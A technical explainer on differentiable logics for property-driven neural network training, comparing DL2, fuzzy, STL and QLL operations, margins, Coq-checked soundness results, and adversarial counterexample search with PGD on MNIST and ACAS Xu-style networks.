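A search for counterexamples works with the negated formula, "d ≤ ε and l ≤ δ". Its penalty is

max(0, d − ε) + max(0, l − δ).

The search changes z to reduce this sum to zero. An image at distance 0.13 with a logit of 2.5 has a penalty of 0.03 + 0.5 = 0.53. An image at distance 0.09 with a logit of 1.2 has a penalty of zero, so it is a counterexample. No factor shrinks near the edge here, but Fischer and colleagues report that gradient methods greedily reduce only one of the two terms because the terms differ in magnitude. Carlini and Wagner had seen the same behaviour in their attacks.

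For example, suppose l = 5 − 18d along the search direction. Moving 0.01 further from x lowers the logit term by 0.18, while outside the ball it raises the distance term by only 0.01. The search therefore leaves the ball and continues to a distance of about 0.167, where the logit reaches 2. The penalty there is about 0.067, and a step in either direction along this line increases it. The search has not found a counterexample, and it may have missed one elsewhere in the ball.

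Multiplying the distance term by a large constant would keep the search closer to the ball, but the right constant depends on how steeply the logit falls, which differs between networks and changes during training.

### Taking the input condition out of the loss

Fischer and colleagues avoid balancing the two terms by removing the distance condition from the penalty. The search lowers only the logit term, and projected gradient descent keeps the image in the ball. For an L-infinity ball, the projection keeps each pixel within ε of its value in x. If a pixel of x is 0.5, ε is 0.1, and a step takes the pixel to 0.63, the projection moves it back to 0.6.

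The requirement stays the same, since images outside the ball cannot violate it. Fischer and colleagues extract a condition in this way when it describes a convex set with a fast projection, such as a line segment or an L1, L2 or L-infinity ball. Other conditions on z stay in the formula.

The extraction also removes the shrinking factor from the training penalty. For an image in the ball with a logit of 1.2, the penalty is now the output hinge alone, max(0, 2 − 1.2) = 0.8, whether the distance is 0, 0.09 or 0.1. Its slope with respect to the logit is −1 at all three distances, which is 100 times as steep as the product's slope at a distance of 0.09.

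The weight update is worth checking when implementing the method from the paper. The published algorithm projects during the search but updates the weights using the penalty of the whole formula, so the factor of 0.01 returns if that formula is the implication. In their robustness experiments, Fischer and colleagues restrict z to the ball in the quantifier, so the formula contains only the condition on the output. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues apply this approach generally, turning the precondition into a box for the search and only the postcondition into a loss. For standard robustness, the whole penalty is then max(0, ‖f(x) − f(z)‖ − δ).

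The literal product can work well for preconditions that do not restrict z. For example, Fischer and colleagues train a classifier with the condition that if an image shows a car, the logit for "truck" must exceed the logit for "dog" by more than δ. "Not (label = car)" becomes "label ≠ car", with a penalty of ξ for cars and 0 for everything else. With ξ = 1, the product is the full output penalty for a car and zero for any other image, as intended.

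Another of their conditions requires the network to give two training images similar output probabilities if the L2 distance d between them is below 7.8. Both images are fixed, so no projection is needed. The rules multiply the output penalty by max(0, 7.8 − d), which is 4.8 for a pair at distance 3 and 0.1 for a pair at distance 7.7. To make all close pairs count equally, an engineer can select the pairs with d < 7.8 and use only the output penalty.

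### Comparing the true class with the others

The output condition can contain several comparisons. Suppose a search finds an image with logits (1.2, 1.5, 0.4) whose true class is the first. Classification robustness requires 1.2 > 1.5 and 1.2 > 0.4. The first comparison has a penalty of 0.3 and the second a penalty of 0, so the conjunction has a penalty of 0.3.

The gradient is −1 for the true logit, 1 for the second logit and 0 for the third. Gradient descent therefore raises the true logit, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. If one step changes each of the first two logits by 0.1, they become 1.3 and 1.4, and the penalty falls to 0.1. If the third logit had started at 1.4, both comparisons would have failed, by 0.3 and 0.2, for a penalty of 0.5. The gradient for the true logit would then have been −2.

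The search uses the negation, which says that the second logit or the third is at least as high as the true one. This is a disjunction, so its penalty is a product:

max(0, 1.2 − 1.5) · max(0, 1.2 − 0.4) = 0 · 0.8 = 0.

The image is a counterexample because it takes only one wrong class with a high enough score. For an image with logits (3, 1, 0.5), the product would be 2 · 2.5 = 5. With many classes, the product can become extremely large or small.

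### Splitting an L-infinity condition

The gradient of an L-infinity norm depends only on the entry with the largest absolute value. Suppose each pixel may change by at most 0.1 and a search has changed three pixels by 0.16, 0.13 and 0.05. The penalty max(0, ‖x − z‖∞ − 0.1) is 0.06, and its gradient is nonzero only for the first pixel, although the second also exceeds the limit.

Fischer and colleagues replace such a condition with one comparison per coordinate, requiring the absolute change in each pixel to be at most 0.1. The penalty becomes 0.06 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.09, and gradient descent can correct the first two pixels at once. The original and split penalties are zero for the same images. Fischer and colleagues use the split in DL2's query language, which searches for inputs that meet a list of conditions, and report that it makes the search much faster.

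The split also changes the size of the penalty. If all 784 pixels of a small image exceed the limit by 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 with the norm and 7.84 with the split, so the weight on any other term may need adjusting.

The split would be harmful in the implication, because "the distance is above ε" means that at least one pixel has changed by more than ε, which is a disjunction over all the pixels. For an unchanged image of 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the distance factor would be 0.1^784, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Extracting the input condition also removes this problem.

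The loss can also omit simple limits on each pixel. One query by Fischer and colleagues requires every value of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image to be between 0 and 255, which amounts to 6,144 comparisons. The optimiser they use for queries can enforce such limits directly, which leaves only 11 terms in the loss before any norms are split.

Projection does not help with norms of outputs, because the search and the training can change the outputs only through the network. The constraint can still be split into a separate hinge for each score. Suppose standard robustness allows each score to change by 0.05, and a search finds changes of 0.30, −0.12 and 0.02. A single hinge on the L-infinity norm gives 0.25 and penalizes only the change in the first score. Three separate hinges give 0.25 + 0.07 + 0 = 0.32 and penalize the changes in the first two.

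### Adding a margin to the threshold

The constant ξ makes the theorem exact for strict comparisons, but its gradient is zero, so it cannot move a logit l off the threshold δ. A small safety margin m > 0 fixes this by requiring l ≥ δ + m instead of l > δ, which gives the penalty max(0, δ + m − l).

With δ = 2 and m = 0.5, a logit of exactly 2 has a penalty of 0.5, and the penalty falls with slope −1 until it reaches zero at a logit of 2.5. A zero penalty now guarantees more than the original requirement, but a positive penalty no longer proves a violation. For example, a logit of 2.3 meets the original requirement and still has a penalty of 0.2.

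The margin partly answers the objection by Capucci and colleagues. If the penalty is below m, the logit must be above δ, so a small positive penalty is enough to show that the comparison holds. The same reasoning extends to longer formulas:

- If every comparison in a conjunction has margin m and the sum of the penalties is below m, each penalty is below m, so every comparison holds.
- If both comparisons in a disjunction have margin m and the product of the penalties is below m², at least one penalty is below m, so at least one comparison holds.

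If the logits are (2.0, 1.6, 0.4), the first class is correct and the margin is 1, the penalties are 0.6 and 0. Their sum is below 1, so the true class has the highest score even though the penalty is not zero. This guarantee applies only to a single image, because a batch with a low average penalty can still include an image with a penalty above 1. Even if every tested image has a low penalty, other images in the ball may have higher ones.

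A margin can also make up for an imperfect search. If the search finds a lowest logit of 1.9 when the true minimum is 1.7, it overestimates the minimum by 0.2. Training with a margin of 0.3 until the search finds nothing below 2.3 would leave the true minimum at 2.1, as long as the search error does not grow, which the hinge does not guarantee.

The third benefit concerns the gradient. The search penalty max(0, l − δ) has a slope only while the requirement holds, and the training penalty max(0, δ − l) has one only when the requirement is violated. A search that maximises the training penalty therefore gets no direction from an image with a logit of 3 when δ = 2. With a margin of 1.5, the same image has a penalty of 0.5 and a slope, so the search can move towards lower logits.

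Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues think that these vanishing gradients are one reason why DL2 did worse than two other logics in their experiments. The other two use the difference δ − l without cutting it off at zero, so the gradient never vanishes. The team trained networks on MNIST, with ε = 0.1, to keep the true class's logit at or above a threshold. This requirement has no "and" or "or", so the logics differ only in how they score the comparison.

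| Training | Accuracy (%) | Constraint security (%) | Verified satisfaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 19.3 | 2.0 |
| DL2 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 24.2 |
| Plain difference (both logics) | 97.5 | 100.0 | 93.4 |

The attack found no counterexamples for any of the networks trained with a logic, but the verifier could prove the requirement on far more images for those trained on the plain difference. For DL2, the verifier reached no verdict within 30 seconds on another 29.2% of images, so the true share that meets the requirement may be higher than 24.2%. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues also suggest a second cause, that the range of the plain difference fits better with the cross-entropy loss, but the experiment does not separate the two causes. A margin keeps the hinge and extends its sloped part by a fixed amount, whereas the plain difference continues to reward higher logits without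 limit.

Margins also affect which comparisons contribute to training. For the logits (1.2, 1.5, 0.4), a margin of 1 raises the second class's penalty from 0.3 to 1.3 and the third's from 0 to 0.2. The third class's logit was already below the true class's, but training now pushes it further below.

Like δ, a margin is meaningful only relative to the scale of the outputs. A network whose true class leads by 0.1 throughout the ball can meet a margin of 1 by multiplying all its logits by 10, without changing any prediction. Any error in the search's estimate of the lead also becomes 10 times larger, so the wider margin gives no extra protection. Fischer and colleagues used a margin of 0.01 for their car condition when they applied it only to training images, and 1 when they applied it to every image within 0.3 of a training image. The gaps between logits that help to choose δ also help to set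 a margin, but training can widen them, so an engineer should measure them again after training.

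## Choosing how to combine several penalties

DL2 adds penalties to encode "and" and multiplies them to encode "or". Taking the maximum for "and" and the minimum for "or" also gives zero exactly when the formula holds, since the maximum of two penalties is zero only if both are, and the minimum is zero if either is. These operations differ mainly in their gradients, which determine how much training improves each comparison.

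### "And": sum, maximum or log-sum-exp

The image in the earlier example has logits (1.2, 1.5, 1.4), and its true class is the first. That class's logit falls short of the other two by 0.3 and 0.2.

| Operation | Penalty | Gradient for the violation of 0.3 | Gradient for the violation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp, p = 5 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
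| Log-sum-exp, p = 50 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The log-sum-exp of two penalties a and b is (1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)), a smooth version of the maximum that gets closer to it as p grows. Its gradient with respect to a is e^(pa) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb)). The gradients with respect to a and b add up to 1, and the larger violation gets the larger share.

Suppose a gradient step of size 0.1 acts directly on the logits. With the sum, they become (1.4, 1.4, 1.3), and no other class is ahead of the first. With the maximum, only the first two logits move, giving (1.3, 1.4, 1.4), and both comparisons still fail by 0.1.

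Summing the penalties corrects more violations in one training step, but the sum grows with the number of comparisons. If the true class trails 99 others by 0.1 each, the sum is 9.9 and the maximum is 0.1, so a weight on the sum that suits ten classes may be far too large for a hundred. The maximum is also easier to interpret, since it is the largest violation.

Ordinary cross-entropy training already uses log-sum-exp with p = 1. The cross-entropy of one image, −log p_y, equals the logarithm of the sum of e^(logit_i − logit_y) over all classes i. This is the log-sum-exp of the differences logit_i − logit_y, including the true class's own difference of zero. For the image above, the cross-entropy is 1.27.

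### "Or": the ACAS Xu requirement

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and neural networks that imitate it are a common test case for verification. These networks score five advisories: "clear of conflict" and four turns (weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). One requirement is that, in certain situations, "clear of conflict" must not score highest. If s_0 is its score and s_1 to s_4 are the others, the formula is

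s_0 ≤ s_1 or s_0 ≤ s_2 or s_0 ≤ s_3 or s_0 ≤ s_4.

This version allows ties, but adding a small margin would exclude them. For a network that chooses the advisory with the lowest score, the requirement that the advice not be "clear of conflict" has the same form with every comparison reversed.

Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 3.2 and the four turns score 3.1, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.2, so the four comparisons fail by 0.1, 1, 2 and 3. The soft minimum in the table is −(1/p)·log(Σ e^(−p·v)), where the sum is over the violations v.

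| | Product | Minimum | Soft minimum, p = 1 | Soft minimum, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.38 | 0.098 |
| Gradient for 0.1 | 6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.989 |
| Gradient for 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.011 |
| Gradient for 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | below 0.001 |
| Gradient for 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

The gradient of the product with respect to one violation is the product of the other three. The nearest alternative therefore gets 30 times as much gradient as the farthest, which is sensible because only one alternative has to hold. But the nearest alternative's gradient depends on how badly the other three fail, even though they don't need to hold. If they failed by 10, 20 and 30 instead, its gradient would be 6,000, although the network would be just as close to meeting the requirement.

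The minimum is simple to program because it equals a single hinge, max(0, s_0 − highest other score). It lowers s_0 and raises only the highest other score. This can be a drawback if the prediction loss keeps that score down while another could rise freely.

The soft minimum gives every alternative some gradient, but at p = 1 it is negative here even though all four comparisons fail. With k alternatives, it can be as much as log(k)/p below the true minimum. For four alternatives, this maximum gap is 1.39 at p = 1 and 0.28 at p = 5.

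### What scale does to the learning rate

Dividing all five scores by ten leaves their order unchanged but reduces the violations to 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The minimum falls by a factor of ten, to 0.01, but the product falls by a factor of 10,000, to 0.00006. The product's gradient for the nearest alternative falls from 6 to 0.006.

A learning rate that works at one scale can fail badly at the other. With the original scores and a step size of 0.1, one step on the product lowers s_0 by 0.71 and raises the nearest alternative by 0.6, a combined change about thirteen times the gap of 0.1. After the division, a step narrows the gap of 0.01 by only 0.0013, so the network needs about eight steps. Scale also affects steps on the minimum, but less strongly. They are twice the size of the gap before the division and twenty times its size afterward.

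Raising the learning rate would also speed up training on the prediction loss, so it is better to change the penalty's weight. Optimisers such as Adam adapt the step size for each network parameter, but they rescale the combined gradient and so don't correct the balance between the prediction loss and the penalty.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues recompute the penalty's weight during training. They set it to half the ratio of the prediction loss's gradient size to the penalty's, so multiplying the penalty by a constant has no effect on the weighted penalty. This doesn't remove differences between images. If one image in a batch has violations of 0.1, 1, 2 and 3 and another has 0.1, 10, 20 and 30, the second still dominates. When every hinge in a batch is zero, the calculation would divide by zero, so it needs a special case.

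The product and its gradients also shrink as training reduces the violations. Halving all four violations divides the penalty by 16 and each gradient by 8. Taking the fourth root makes the penalty proportional to the scores again, but the gradient for the nearest alternative then grows without limit as that violation alone approaches zero. The gradient is 2.2 at a violation of 0.1 and about 70 at 0.001.

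For log-sum-exp and the soft minimum, dividing the scores by ten has the same effect on the gradient shares as dividing p by ten. In the example, this rescaling changes the soft minimum at p = 5 from 0.098 to −0.15, so a violated formula looks satisfied. Like δ and the margin, p is meaningful only for a given scale of outputs.

### Shadow-lifting

The difference between the sum and the maximum also matters in robotics. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) uses signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on behaviour over time, such as "reach the target within ten seconds and always stay clear of the wall". A robustness metric scores how well a robot's movement meets the requirement. Here a higher score is better, and a score of zero or more means the requirement holds.

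The traditional metric scores an "and" as the minimum of its parts' scores. It treats "always" as an "and" over every moment in an interval, so one formula can have many parts. If several parts share the lowest score, improving one of them does not change the overall score. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. Their learning algorithm tries random variations of a controller and moves towards those that score better, so it cannot benefit from an improvement that leaves the score unchanged.

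An "and" is shadow-lifting if improving any one part improves the whole. One definition requires this only where all parts have the same nonzero score, and the derivative with respect to each part must be positive there. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues use a stronger definition, in which the whole improves with each part everywhere. The sum and log-sum-exp meet both definitions. The maximum meets neither, because if two penalties are both 0.3, lowering one leaves the maximum at 0.3.

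### Why no operation has all three properties

Two further properties, idempotence and associativity, come from ordinary logic. An operation is idempotent if "A and A" has the same value as A, so stating a condition twice changes nothing. It is associative if the placement of brackets makes no difference. Varnai and Dimarogonas argue that no "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once.

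An idempotent and associative operation gives the same result for the scores (1, 1, 1.1) and (1, 1.1, 1.1), because it can merge repeated scores and reduce both to (1, 1.1). But the second case has made more progress, so a shadow-lifting operation should give it a higher score.

A short calculation proves the general claim for any operation f that is differentiable where its inputs are equal. Let u and v be the derivatives of f with respect to its first and second inputs when both equal 1.

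1. Idempotence means f(a, a) = a. Raising both inputs by a small amount h must raise the result by h, so u + v = 1.
2. Associativity means f(f(a, b), c) = f(a, f(b, c)). Start with all three at 1 and raise only a by h. To first order, the left side rises by u²h and the right side by uh, so u² = u, and u is 0 or 1.
3. If u is 0, the first input is in shadow. If u is 1, then v is 0 and the second input is in shadow.

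Papers disagree about whether the theorem has been proved. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* reports that the proof fails within its own framework and calls the claim a conjecture, while *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* and Affeldt and colleagues cite it as proved. The calculation above settles whether the theorem holds for differentiable operations on two real numbers.

### What each logic gives up

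Every differentiable logic therefore lacks at least one of the three properties. The table lists each logic's "and" on that logic's own scale.

| Logic | Scale | "A and B" | Property given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 is true, higher is worse | a + b | idempotence |
| Gödel | 0 to 1, 1 is true | min(a, b) | shadow-lifting |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1, 1 is true | max(a + b − 1, 0) | idempotence, shadow-lifting |
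| Yager | 0 to 1, 1 is true | max(1 − ((1 − a)^r + (1 − b)^r)^(1/r), 0) | idempotence, shadow-lifting |
| Product | 0 to 1, 1 is true | a · b | idempotence |
| STL measure | 0 or more is true, higher is better | a weighted combination | associativity |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | 0 or less is true, lower is better | (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | idempotence |

DL2's loss of idempotence has a simple effect. If an engineer writes the same condition twice, its penalty doubles.

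**Fuzzy logics.** In the four fuzzy logics, truth ranges from 0 to 1. If A is 0.4 true and B is 0.5 true, "A and B" is 0.4 true in Gödel logic, 0 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.22 in Yager logic with r = 2, and 0.2 in product logic. The Łukasiewicz function for "and" is flat at these values, so training receives no gradient from it. In product logic, the gradient with respect to A is the truth value of B, and vice versa. When both are 0.01 true, both gradients are 0.01, so training is slowest when "A and B" is furthest from true.

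**The STL measure.** Varnai and Dimarogonas kept idempotence and shadow-lifting. Let m be the lowest score, d_i = (a_i − m)/m for each score a_i, and ν a positive constant. Their "and" is

- the sum of a_i · e^(−ν·d_i), divided by the sum of e^(−ν·d_i), if m is positive;
- the sum of m · e^((1+ν)·d_i), divided by the sum of e^(ν·d_i), if m is negative;
- 0, if m is 0.

The result now depends on how the scores are grouped. With ν = 1, combining the scores 1, 1 and 2 all at once gives 1.16, combining the two 1s first gives 1.27, and combining a 1 with the 2 first gives 1.12. The measure also meets only the original definition of shadow-lifting. Scores of −1 and 0 combine to −0.83, but scores of −1 and 3 combine to −0.98, so improving a part that already holds can lower the combined score. Dividing by m also causes problems when m is near zero, so Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues had to leave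 out the comparison of the true class with itself, which is always zero.

**Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL).** Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues tested this logic in 2026. It uses log-sum-exp for "and" and the soft minimum for "or":

- "A and B" is (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)).
- "A or B" is −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).

Both are associative and shadow-lifting in the stronger sense. Neither is idempotent, because "A and A" gives a + log(2)/p and "A or A" gives a − log(2)/p, instead of a. The size of this error does not depend on a. It is 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 5, and it approaches zero as p grows.

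For an "and", this error acts like a built-in margin. Suppose the true class leads each of nine others by 0.4. At p = 5, the result is −0.4 + log(9)/5 = 0.04, so a formula that holds counts as slightly violated. A violated "and" never counts as holding, because log-sum-exp is never below the maximum. A violated "or" can, as the soft minimum of −0.38 in the ACAS Xu example showed. The theorem that a formula holds if its QLL value is zero or less applies only in the limit of infinite p, where the operations become the ordinary maximum and minimum.

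QLL also has a second "and", which is a plain sum. The two kinds of "and" come from linear logic, a system from the 1980s in which one joins independent statements and the other joins statements that share a context. The team trained its networks with log-sum-exp.

### Combining and clipping are separate choices

A logic must also define the violation of a comparison that holds. The hinge sets it to zero, while the STL measure and QLL keep its sign, so under those two a comparison that holds by 3 has a violation of −3. Papers often present this choice together with the choice of operation, but an engineer can make them separately, although some combinations fail.

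| Operation | With clipped violations | With signed violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sum for "and" | zero exactly when every part holds | a part that holds by 3 hides one that fails by 1 |
| Maximum for "and" | zero exactly when every part holds | zero or less exactly when every part holds |
| Log-sum-exp for "and" | never zero; at least log(k)/p for k parts | zero or less only if every part holds |
| Product for "or" | zero exactly when some part holds | positive when two parts hold and no others exist |
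| Minimum for "or" | zero exactly when some part holds | zero or less exactly when some part holds |

The sum and the product therefore need clipping, the maximum and minimum work either way, and log-sum-exp suits signed violations.

The sum passes on the full gradient of each penalty, but the hinge of a satisfied comparison is clipped to zero and has no gradient. Shadow-lifting therefore does not restore the gradients that clipping removes, which is why Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues can list DL2 both as shadow-lifting and as having vanishing gradients.

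The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments. On a formula with an "and", DL2 and QLL differ both in how they combine violations and in whether they clip them. Networks trained with QLL had higher verified satisfaction in these tests, but the team calls its results inconclusive about which difference caused the improvement. Training with the maximum twice, once on clipped and once on signed violations, would isolate the effect of clipping.

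### What machine-checked proofs found

Two of the papers check these logics with Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows. These checks exposed several errors and gaps.

*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* reports that Yager logic is unsound, meaning that a formula can have the value "true" without being true. Its authors had tried to prove the logic sound by analogy with other fuzzy logics. Łukasiewicz logic, which is Yager logic with r = 1, shows the problem. In the paper's fuzzy version of comparisons, "3 ≤ 1" has a truth value of 1 − (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds truth values up to a limit of 1, so "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" comes out as completely true. Using the proof assistant, the authors also found mistakes in how they had scaled comparisons to fit between 0 and 1.

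For the STL measure, the same paper proves soundness only for formulas without "not". The measure negates a formula by reversing the sign of its score. For example, "3 = 3" scores 0, which counts as true. Reversing the sign gives 0 again, so "not (3 = 3)" also counts as true.

Varnai and Dimarogonas sketched a proof of shadow-lifting only for positive scores. The formalisation added the missing case and showed that when n parts are equal, the derivative with respect to each is 1/n. It first required a proof of L'Hôpital's rule, a standard result about limits of fractions, because the proof library did not include one.

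Affeldt and colleagues later proved that the STL "and" approaches the minimum as ν grows. In the limit it becomes associative and stops being shadow-lifting, as the theorem requires. They also point out that DL2's rule for "and", a sum, does not determine its rule for "or", a product. In ordinary logic it would, because "A or B" is equivalent to "not (not A and not B)", but DL2 has no operation for "not" that could connect the two. Their formal proof rules for DL2 leave out the product.

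Both papers check shadow-lifting only for "and". The gradients that DL2 and QLL give to the alternatives in an "or" are easy to calculate, but these proofs do not cover them.

### Which operation suits which formula

A single comparison needs no combining operation, so the only decisions are whether to clip it and what margin to add.

A sum of hinges with a margin is the simplest choice for an "and" over comparisons in the same units, such as the logits of ten classes. With hundreds of classes, the maximum or log-sum-exp keeps the penalty from growing in proportion to the number of classes. For log-sum-exp, p should be large enough that log(k)/p is small compared with the gaps between logits. With k = 9 comparisons and typical gaps of 2, p = 5 gives 0.44, which is acceptable.

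If the comparisons have different units, dividing each violation by a typical size before combining them puts them on a similar scale. Without this scaling, the maximum will usually come from the quantity with the largest numbers, which will also dominate the sum.

For an "or" with two alternatives, the product works well when typical violations are around 1. The minimum is safer when there are more alternatives or the violations are on a different scale. The soft minimum is useful when training might need to switch to another alternative, but its sign is not reliable evidence that the formula holds. An "or" is also harder to handle with proved bounds, because different alternatives may hold for different inputs in the ball.

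Formulas that mix "and" with "or" need the most care. Suppose the formula is "A and (B or C)" and all three comparisons fail by 0.1. DL2 gives A a penalty of 0.1 and the "or" a penalty of 0.01. The gradient is 1 for A but only 0.1 for B and for C, so training puts much less weight on the "or". Using the maximum for "and" and the minimum for "or" keeps every part in the original units and gives both halves a value of 0.1, but the maximum passes a gradient to only one half at a time. Log-sum-exp with the soft minimum passes a gradient to all three comparisons. With either soft operation, violations should be counted by evaluating the original formula, not by checking the sign of the loss.

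## Training on violations found by search

The penalty is computed at a single image, but the requirement covers every image in a ball, so training needs a way to choose an image. Adversarial training searches the ball for an image with a large violation, then changes the weights to reduce the penalty there.

### The training loop

1. Sample a batch of training images x with their true classes y.
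2. For each x, search the allowed set for an image z that violates the postcondition as badly as possible. Only z changes during the search, while the weights stay fixed.
3. Compute the output penalty at z.
4. Compute the task loss, usually the cross-entropy at x, and add the penalty multiplied by a weight λ.
5. Treat z as a constant and take one gradient step on the weights to reduce the total.

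The next batch needs a new search because the weights have changed.

Consider an image with two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.2), and a network whose true-class logit is 5z₁ − 3z₂ + 0.7. Let ε = 0.1 and δ = 2. The logit at x is 2.6, so x meets the requirement. PGD moves each pixel by a fixed step, here 0.06, in whichever direction lowers the logit. The first step leads to (0.44, 0.26), where the logit is 2.12. The second leads to (0.38, 0.32), which is outside the ball, so the projection moves it back to (0.4, 0.3). The logit there is 1.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

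The penalty's gradient with respect to the two weights and the constant is (−0.4, −0.3, −1). With λ = 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 and no task loss, the update changes the weights to 5.02 and −2.985 and the constant to 0.75. The logit at z rises to 1.8625 and the penalty falls to 0.1375.

An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. In this example, that step would reach the worst corner because the logit is linear. In a real network, the gradient changes along the way, so several smaller steps usually find images with a higher loss.

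### Projection, restarts and step sizes

Projecting onto a box, such as an L-infinity ball restricted to valid pixel values, clips each coordinate to its limits. Projecting onto an L2 ball of radius ε shortens the change z − x to length ε if it is longer. With ε = 0.5, a change of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and becomes (0.3, 0.4). Clipping the pixels to the valid range afterwards keeps the image in the ball, because x is valid and clipping therefore never moves the image further from x.

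Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues store a lower and an upper limit for every input alongside each training example, so the same search code handles balls and boxes. When inputs have different ranges, a single step size can be too large for some and too small for others. In the drone data, six steps of 0.1 cross the whole range of vertical velocities, but fifty steps move the horizontal position by at most 5 metres of its 41-metre range. Setting each input's step to a fixed fraction of its range avoids this problem.

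A search can also end at an image with a larger violation than its neighbours but not the largest in the set. Restarting the search from several random points and keeping the largest violation reduces this risk. If each start has a 20% chance of leading to a counterexample, two independent starts both fail to find one 64% of the time, and thirty all fail 0.1% of the time. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues used 20 steps and 30 restarts for handwritten digits, or 600 gradient computations per weight update. For the drone they used 50 steps and 80 restarts, or 4,000 computations. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used 20 steps and only two restarts on MNIST.

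Both teams replaced plain PGD with AutoPGD, a method by Croce and Hein, because plain PGD's success depends heavily on its settings. AutoPGD begins with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

### What the search should optimise

The search can maximise the formula's penalty or minimise the penalty of its negation. Both objectives describe the same counterexamples, but their gradients are very different.

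When the logit at x is 2.6 and δ = 2, the formula's penalty is on the flat part of the hinge, so a search that starts at x and tries to maximise the penalty never moves. The training penalty is then zero, even though the ball contains an image with a logit of 1.8. The negation's penalty is max(0, 2.6 − 2) = 0.6 and has a slope of 1 with respect to the logit, so a search that minimises this penalty lowers the logit from the first step.

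Minimising the negation's penalty has a different drawback, since the search stops at the first counterexample. The table repeats the two-pixel example with steps of 0.02, each lowering the logit by 0.16.

| Search objective | Value at x | Slope at x | Final logit | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise max(0, 2 − logit) | 0 | 0 | 2.60 | 0 |
| Minimise max(0, logit − 2) | 0.6 | 1 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
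| Minimise logit − 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.20 |

The plain difference in the last row works both before and after the search crosses the threshold, so an engineer can search with it and still train on the hinge.

Fischer and colleagues search for violations by minimising the negation's penalty. The equations in Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues instead maximise the postcondition's penalty over the box, and those in Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues maximise the formula's loss over the ball. Maximising does not weaken the search for logics whose comparisons keep their sign, but it does for DL2. The DL2 results in both Flinkow papers therefore combine DL2's penalties with a weaker search than the original DL2 paper used.

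*Property-Driven Training*, a tutorial for the neural network specification language Vehicle, explains that ordinary adversarial training also maximises a loss. That loss is the prediction loss. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. The slope gets small when the network is confident but never reaches zero. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small slope still produces a full step.

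Random restarts partly compensate for a flat objective, because some starting points already violate the requirement. In the MNIST experiment of Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, the ordinary network violated the requirement on 14.4% of random images in the balls, and the network trained with DL2 on 1.9%. If every ball had the average rate, 30 random starts would include a violation 99% of the time for the ordinary network but only 44% for the DL2 network, so the search would get weaker as the network improved.

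Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues tested each network with two attacks to measure how much the choice of attack affects the results. One attack was built from the logic used in the network's training and the other from QLL. The table gives constraint security in percent. In the last requirement, the logit of a piece of clothing must be at least as high as every footwear logit, and the logit of a piece of footwear must be at least as high as every clothing logit.

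| Requirement | Trained with | Attack from the same logic | Attack from QLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit threshold, MNIST | DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 |
| Logit threshold, MNIST | QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Logit threshold, Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 100.0 | 39.4 |
| Logit threshold, Fashion-MNIST | QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Clothing and footwear | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 |
| Clothing and footwear | STL measure, ν = 5 | 99.8 | 56.2 |
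| Clothing and footwear | QLL, p = 5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

For the logit threshold, the QLL attack maximises δ − logit without clipping. Removing the clipping revealed counterexamples for more than a third of the MNIST images on which the DL2 attack had found none. The result for the STL measure probably comes from the way the measure combines several comparisons. Clipping cannot explain that result, because the STL measure keeps the sign of each comparison.

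### Attacking each rival class separately

When the postcondition is a conjunction, a counterexample needs to violate only one of its parts, so the search can be split into one search per part. For classification robustness, each search minimises logit_y − logit_i over the ball for one rival class i, which means nine searches when there are ten classes. Training then uses the image with the largest violation.

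Searching separately for each rival class does not change the worst violation, because maximising over images first or over rivals first gives the same result. It can also find counterexamples that a single search misses. Suppose the search can vary only t, between −1 and 1, and starts from x at t = 0. The true class leads rival B by 0.5 − 0.3t and rival C by 2.5 + 2.8t. A search that always attacks the closest rival starts with B, moves to t = 1 and stops there, with the true class still ahead by 0.2. A separate search for C moves to t = −1 and finds a counterexample, where C leads the true class by 0.3.

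DL2's search minimises the product of the clipped leads. In this example it finds a counterexample, because the product falls as t decreases. But if there is another rival, D, with the same scores as B, the product of the three leads falls as t increases, and the search ends at t = 1 without finding a counterexample.

Training can also keep one image for each rival and add up their penalties. Each comparison can have its own worst image because "every z satisfies A and B" means the same as "every z satisfies A, and every z satisfies B". Training for the requirement that the drone controller's output stay between 0.184 and 0.19 takes only two searches, one for the lowest output and one for the highest.

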